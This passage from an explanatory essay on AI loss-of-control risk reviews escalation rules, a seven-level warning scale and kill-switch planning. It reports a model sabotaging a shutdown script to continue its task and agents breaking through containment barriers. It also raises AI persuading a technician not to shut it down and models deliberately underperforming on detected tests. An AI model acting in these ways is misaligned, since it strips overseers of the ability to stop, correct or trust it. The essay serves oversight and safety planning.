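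Somani and colleagues also found that companies' safety rules had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A year later, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents' message board and advised that the test could continue. The RAND team recommends written rules for escalating such alerts and regular exercises to practise them. The team also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

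Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale for these decisions. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. In simplified form, the levels are:

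| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators together, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls and large-scale harm, with few ways to contain it |

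Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level of their scale applies today. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to classify, because it began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but did measurable harm to a real company, which suggests Level 4. The scale would be more useful if it rated where the harm occurred separately from where the AI was running. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

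An emergency plan for a system that depends on human upkeep should include controls, out of the system's reach, that can cut off its computing and electricity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue its task. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but didn't eliminate it for every model. An agent can't edit a switch that a technician operates by hand, though it might persuade the technician not to use it.

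A power switch works best when the system runs in a few known places, and would do little against a worm that had spread to thousands of machines. A shutdown plan also has to account for everyone else who uses the same servers. If the shutdown would cut off hospitals' prescription service, the person at the switch will hesitate, so the hospitals need a backup they have already tested.

A government could also track how many people it takes to keep AI running, as Cotra suggests. Even a rough count would help, because the trend matters more than the total. A count that is wrong by the same factor every year will still show whether the number has halved. A rapid fall would warn people that they were losing the ability to stop AI by withdrawing their labour, possibly years before AI became self-sufficient.

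### Does this divert effort from stronger systems?

Some researchers think the greater danger comes from later, more capable systems, so work on partially capable ones could be a distraction. The low-competence post summarises an argument by John Wentworth that early AI may convince people it has solved the alignment of its stronger successors when it has not. If he is right, success in containing weak systems could do harm by making people overconfident. Skilled safety researchers are also scarce, and a team that investigates thousands of minor incidents has less time for theory.

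The post's author replies that both dangers are real, and that people have to survive the weaker systems before they meet the stronger ones. Studying incompetent responses may also reveal easy improvements. This argument is persuasive for institutions, because a reporting law, a practised emergency plan or a faster way to update hospital software would help against AI of any strength. These measures also need mostly officials, auditors and engineers, who aren't the people Wentworth would need.

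The reply is weaker for technical barriers. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers that its engineers presumably thought were adequate, and a stronger model may break through the repaired ones. A company would have to retest its barriers with each new model, and a model that detected the test might deliberately underperform.
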